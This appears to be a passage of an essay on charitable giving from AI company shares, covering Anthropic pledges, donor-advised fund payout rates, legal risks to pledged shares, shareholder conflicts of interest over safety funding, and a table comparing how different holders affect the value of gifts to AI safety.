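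Anthropic's staff have a stronger incentive to keep their pledges than its founders do. If a long-serving employee pledges $100,000 of shares, which Anthropic matches three to one, and then doesn't donate them, charities lose $400,000. By the end of September, Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares for these matches, but how many it donates depends on whether staff keep their pledges.

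### Safety or another cause

A donor can keep a pledge in full without funding any safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the founders' pledge in an essay about AI's risks. But Sataua reports that Amodei based the pledge on a duty to address AI's economic consequences and was worried about extreme concentration of wealth. A founder could meet that duty by giving cash to poor families. The US Treasury secretary says at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

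Anthropic's own early gifts have also been split between AI safety and other causes. It has pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, though Canelakes classes that as policy spending rather than charity.

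Staff may give more to safety. According to UA.News, TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that donations may go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. But many of those groups work on global poverty or animal welfare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to handle more money, and the head of Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

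The online estimate of how much Anthropic money will fund good safety work implies that g is 70% for safety-minded philanthropists, 17% for the founders and 14% for the staff. The founders' figure is about a fifth of what they have pledged. These guesses are rough, but it seems right that g is higher for the philanthropists, since a donor who invested in order to fund safety is more likely to do so than one who became rich by working at an AI company.

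A donor may do more good by switching causes if the worst risks from AI look much smaller in 2033, or if other donors have already funded the best safety projects. A donor who wants to keep that option should count the later gift at its value in whatever cause they would then choose. But anyone estimating how much safety work their investment will pay for should count money given to other causes as a loss.

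### Money that waits after the exit

American donor-advised funds reportedly paid out 25.2% of their assets in fiscal 2024, about five times the 5% that private foundations generally have to spend. At that rate, most money would seem to leave within a few years.

The payout rate is total grants divided by total assets, so a donor can't infer from it what happens to a typical account. If every account paid out 25.2% of its balance each year, 87% of today's money would reach charities within seven years, ignoring investment growth. If instead accounts holding 28% of the money paid out 90% a year and the rest paid nothing, the average in the first year would be the same, but 72% of the money would still not have moved after seven years. Active donors can keep the average high by refilling their accounts and granting the new money, even if the other accounts still pay nothing. Grants from one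 donor-advised fund to another can also raise the rate, although no working charity has received anything.

Donors can legally leave an account idle, and those who have already taken the tax deduction may feel that they have finished giving. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects younger people working in AI to give faster than earlier donors did, according to KSL. He may be right, though Daffy is one of the companies Anthropic uses for its staff's gifts.

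A charity that owns shares can also be slow to give money away. According to one 2026 account, the Future of Life Institute holds several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025. If its endowment is $300 million, it paid out about 10% of it that year. The $30 million may leave out what the institute spends on its own campaigns.

The effect of waiting depends on how fast a dollar becomes less useful. Money that sits in an index fund at 7% a year for four years after the exit does 7% more good than if it were granted at the exit, provided a dollar becomes 5% less useful each year. If a dollar becomes 20% less useful each year, the money does 46% less good.

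### Creditors, divorce and death

FTX's Anthropic shares went to its creditors, and smaller donors can lose their investments to creditors too. A startup founder who guaranteed a loan, or a doctor who loses a lawsuit, may have to sell shares they meant to give away. In a divorce, a court may treat shares bought during the marriage as joint property, so half of them could go to a spouse who never agreed to donate them. If the donor dies without a will, the shares pass to relatives.

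For most people these risks are modest over seven years, and a will that names a charity removes much of the risk from death. Couples can also agree on the plan before they invest. The risks are larger for someone whose salary, savings and shares all depend on the AI industry, because a crash could leave them in debt and shrink the money they planned to give.

Giving the shares away early protects them from most of these claims, but a bankruptcy court can sometimes recover recent gifts, particularly if the donor was already insolvent or obtained the money by fraud.

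### Does owning the shares change what a donor funds?

Suppose a donor owns $10 million of shares in an AI developer and is considering a $100,000 grant to a campaign for stricter regulation. The grant has a 1% chance of producing a law that cuts the company's value by 20%. The donor's expected loss on the shares is $20,000, a fifth of the grant. With $1 billion of shares, the expected loss is $2 million, or 20 times the grant.

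Putting the shares into a nonprofit removes the personal gain but leaves the rest of the conflict. If the nonprofit will spend everything on safety, a $2 million loss from the campaign means $2 million less for safety work, so its managers can sincerely believe that rejecting the campaign protects the cause. They should reject it only if it would do less good than the lost grants, and they are poorly placed to judge that fairly. The OpenAI Foundation shares much of its board with the company whose shares it owns, and one writer on safety funding expects it to avoid any work that would materially affect OpenAI's position.

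The conflict is usually tiny for a seed investor. With the same odds, the expected loss on a $100,000 stake would be $200. Competition between safety projects is a more realistic problem. Someone who owns part of a startup that sells monitoring software may hesitate to fund a nonprofit that plans to release similar software for free.

Owning shares can also make criticism harder. In an online discussion of Jaan Tallinn's investments, a critic told him that buying shares looks like an endorsement and can make it socially harder to speak out later. The critic suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before they buy. Tallinn replied that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate too. He has still said publicly, as a shareholder, that Anthropic disappointed him by not signing the call for a pause.

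It is hard to tell whether Moskovitz's Anthropic shares have changed what Coefficient Giving supports. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, one critic accused it of being reluctant to fund people who wanted to stop the AI companies, and pointed to the shares and to friendships between its staff and Anthropic's. Another critic agreed that it avoided controversial groups but attributed this to concern for its reputation and to Moskovitz's politics. Both were judging from outside. The second critic also guessed that Redwood Research could no longer get funding from it, but Redwood later received the $36 million grant.

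Some organisations refuse money because of where it comes from. According to the second critic, the evaluator METR and the research non-profit Alignment Research Center mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants to limit conflicts of interest. They then took a large share of other donors' money, which left less for everyone else. A donor with shares in an AI laboratory can partly offset this by funding groups that don't need to be independent, so that donors without such ties can support the evaluators.

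Defenders of shareholding reply that a company may listen to its owners. That seems true mainly for staff at Anthropic. Employees get special votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting employees and founders together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Outside shareholders have no such power, and the shares in the Public Benefit Fund carry no votes.

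They also point out that people without shares change their minds, follow their friends and avoid embarrassing grants. This is fair, and if the second critic is right, politics limited Open Philanthropy more than Anthropic shares did. But a shareholder has a financial bias in addition to those. Selling the shares largely removes it, so a donor who can't grant the money immediately can still reduce the conflict by moving it into a broad index fund.

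### Who should hold the shares?

The next table compares g for four kinds of holder, using invented but plausible figures. It assumes that 20% of personal investors abandon their plan over seven years, and that the rest lose 5% to creditors, divorce or death. It also assumes that every holder earns 7% a year on the money between the exit and the grant. The last two columns combine all four losses, including the loss from delay after the exit.

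| Holder | Share still available for charity | Part of that going to safety | Wait after the exit | g if a dollar loses 5% of its value a year | g if it loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, personally | 76% | 80% | 1 year | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Donor-advised fund | 100% | 80% | 4 years | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Charity that funds only AI safety | 100% | 95% | 2 years | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Charity with several causes | 100% | 40% | 2 years | 0.41 | 0.29 |

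At a 5% decline, a startup that does no good itself has to return 2.3x after seven years to match a grant today if the donor holds the shares personally, 1.7x if they are held through a donor-advised fund, and 1.5x if they are held through a charity that funds only safety. Through the charity that has several causes, it has to return 3.5x, which is more than startups have returned on average.

At a 20% decline, the donor-advised fund does worse than the personal investor, because the harm from the long wait outweighs the benefit of the fund's protection. Every holder then needs a return of nearly 7x or more, so better arrangements for holding the shares would not make an average investment worthwhile.

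A small donor usually can't set up a charity like Macroscopic Ventures, and giving the shares to an existing one means accepting its judgement about when to sell and what to fund. With a donor-advised fund, the donor can still make those recommendations, write down a date by which the account must be empty, and name a successor who cares about AI safety. If these steps cut the wait from four years to one, g at a 20% decline would rise from 0.43 to 0.68, almost as high as for the specialised charity.
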